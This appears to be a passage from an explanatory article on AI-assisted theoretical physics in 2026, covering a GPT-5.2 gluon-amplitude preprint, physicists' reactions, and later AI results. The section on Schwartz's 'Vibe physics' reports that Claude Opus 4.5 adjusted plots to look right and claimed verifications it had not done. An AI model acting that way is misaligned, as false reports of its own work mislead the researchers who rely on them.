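Brandhuber and colleagues also tried a geometric method that produces ordinary tree amplitudes from an integral over a space called a Grassmannian. It reproduced every factor of the superamplitude except the stripped amplitude, which the physicists had worked on for a year and wrote in a short form only with GPT-5.2 Pro's help. They suspect that the integral needs a more careful choice of path when all the variables are real. Physicists can often build a gravity amplitude from two copies of a gluon amplitude. The extension to supergravity replaces signs with absolute values, which looks like the result of such a "double copy", but Brandhuber and colleagues couldn't say what the two copies are.

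According to a note in the paper, Claude Opus 4.6 helped with most of the calculations, and the physicists confirmed all of them. Physicists at another university had extended the GPT-5.2 result within six weeks, using a model from one of OpenAI's rivals.

Separate calculations by Serrani and Skvortsov and in *Self-Dual Yang-Mills in AdS4* also agree with the four-gluon amplitude. None of this work contradicts the main claim. Brandhuber and colleagues disagree with the preprint about complex momenta but accept the result in Klein space.

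They also defend studying amplitudes that no experiment can measure, citing the three-gluon amplitude as a precedent. But that amplitude is useful because the standard recursion builds amplitudes for real collisions from it, and the new ones have no such use so far. Brandhuber and colleagues suggest looking for one in twistor theory, in celestial holography (an attempt to describe scattering by a theory on the boundary of spacetime), and in self-dual Yang–Mills theory, where the known one-loop amplitudes might show signs of the tree amplitudes.

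OpenAI said in February that the gluon preprint was "being submitted for publication". Miller's reference list in August gave journal details for several other papers published in 2026 but not for either preprint, so probably neither had appeared in a journal by then.

### What physicists made of it

OpenAI's announcement included endorsements from prominent physicists Nima Arkani-Hamed and Nathaniel Craig of the University of California, Santa Barbara. Arkani-Hamed had been curious about these degenerate scattering processes since he ran into them about fifteen years earlier, and he was excited by the "strikingly simple expressions" in the preprint. His opinion of the formula is useful because he was interested in the same physics long before OpenAI was involved.

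Craig called the preprint "clearly journal-level research" and predicted that its novelty would inspire further publications. The prediction came true within months. He also considered the paper a template for checking ideas from language models, since experts had worked with GPT-5.2 and verified its output.

Both quotations seem sincere, but OpenAI chose them for its own announcement, and companies don't usually include lukewarm reviews in their announcements. By November, Craig was a visiting scientist at OpenAI.

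Krys had no such connection and says he tried hard not to be impressed. He had used the vanishing of single-minus amplitudes in his own calculations for years without questioning it. He judges that shortening the formulas took the skill of a PhD student and that the proof took more. He puts his chance of finding it without strong assistance below 5 percent. He calls the episode his personal "Move 37", after a move the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016 that professional players at first took for a mistake. He is less certain about the graviton paper. He says he understands perhaps 30 percent of it, compared with 90 percent of the gluon paper.

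He still ranks the physicists' first step, doubting the textbook argument, above anything the models did. To test whether a model could have taken that step, he gave Claude Opus 4.6 three prompts, each three or four times, with web search off. When he asked only whether the argument has exceptions, the model discussed loops and better proofs. It found the flaw only after a hint. In his most explicit prompt, he said that the argument fails for special momenta and asked for the signature of the spacetime, meaning its numbers of time and space dimensions. This was a very large hint to look outside ordinary spacetime. The test suggests that in early 2026 the hard part for a model was suspecting that the argument had a flaw.

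Arkani-Hamed commented on a formula, Craig on a standard of research, and Krys mostly on AI. Their praise is compatible with particle theorist Zvi Bern's view that the ideas themselves are not revolutionary. The result matters to physics because it corrects a textbook statement and offers a promising lead on the self-dual puzzle, but it is famous mainly for how the authors found it.

### Beside other AI work in physics

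In March 2026, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz described a different kind of collaboration in *Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026). He gave Claude Opus 4.5 a problem at the level of a second-year graduate student, which he was confident he could solve himself. The task was to correct a prediction about the spray of particles from electron–positron collisions at a point where the usual approximation fails. Claude took two weeks and 110 drafts to finish work that would normally take a year. But it also adjusted plots to look right, claimed to have verified things it hadn't, and built the first version on a wrong central formula. Schwartz needed hours to find that error and had to prescribe the standard checks one at a time. He supplied the judgment at every stage, whereas the gluon authors supplied a question and a year of preparation and then checked a finished proof. The two projects used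 different models on different kinds of problems, so we can't tell from them which model was better. A conjectured gluon formula is also easier to test, because physicists can compare it with the known cases in minutes.

Well-posed calculations soon became much less of an obstacle. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, describes a test by Suvrat Raju, a theorist in Bengaluru, using unpublished problems that each take a leading specialist about a day. In preliminary results that Raju presented in September, leading models solved about 60 percent of them. Huxiu's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra eventually solved 49 of the 50 and found mistakes in the human solutions. Craig's own project with Astra, described in OpenAI's *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice* in November, began with a more developed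 idea than the gluon work, in which the physicists believed a short formula existed but had no strategy for finding it. Craig's aim was to define the theory of the known particles on a grid of points, without treating their interactions as small corrections. This is difficult partly because the weak force treats left- and right-handed particles differently, while the natural way of putting a left-handed particle on a grid creates an unwanted right-handed partner. According to Newsroom America's *Physicist Proposes Candidate Lattice Definition of the Standard Model* (2026), Craig had a strategy but couldn't prove that it worked in every case, and Astra took the lead on the detailed proof.

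The largest of these results came in October 2026, when OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which contains gluons but no quarks, exists as a well-defined mathematical theory in four dimensions. The tree formula of February gives one piece of an approximation to that theory, while the proof, which is 1,147 pages long according to Huxiu, deals with the whole theory without approximation. The proof confirmed what physicists had assumed for decades, whereas the February preprint contradicted what they believed. Huxiu reports that the proof has passed a review. People had posed the question long before, and the task of interpreting the result has gone to a collaboration chaired by David Gross, according to the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics' *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*.
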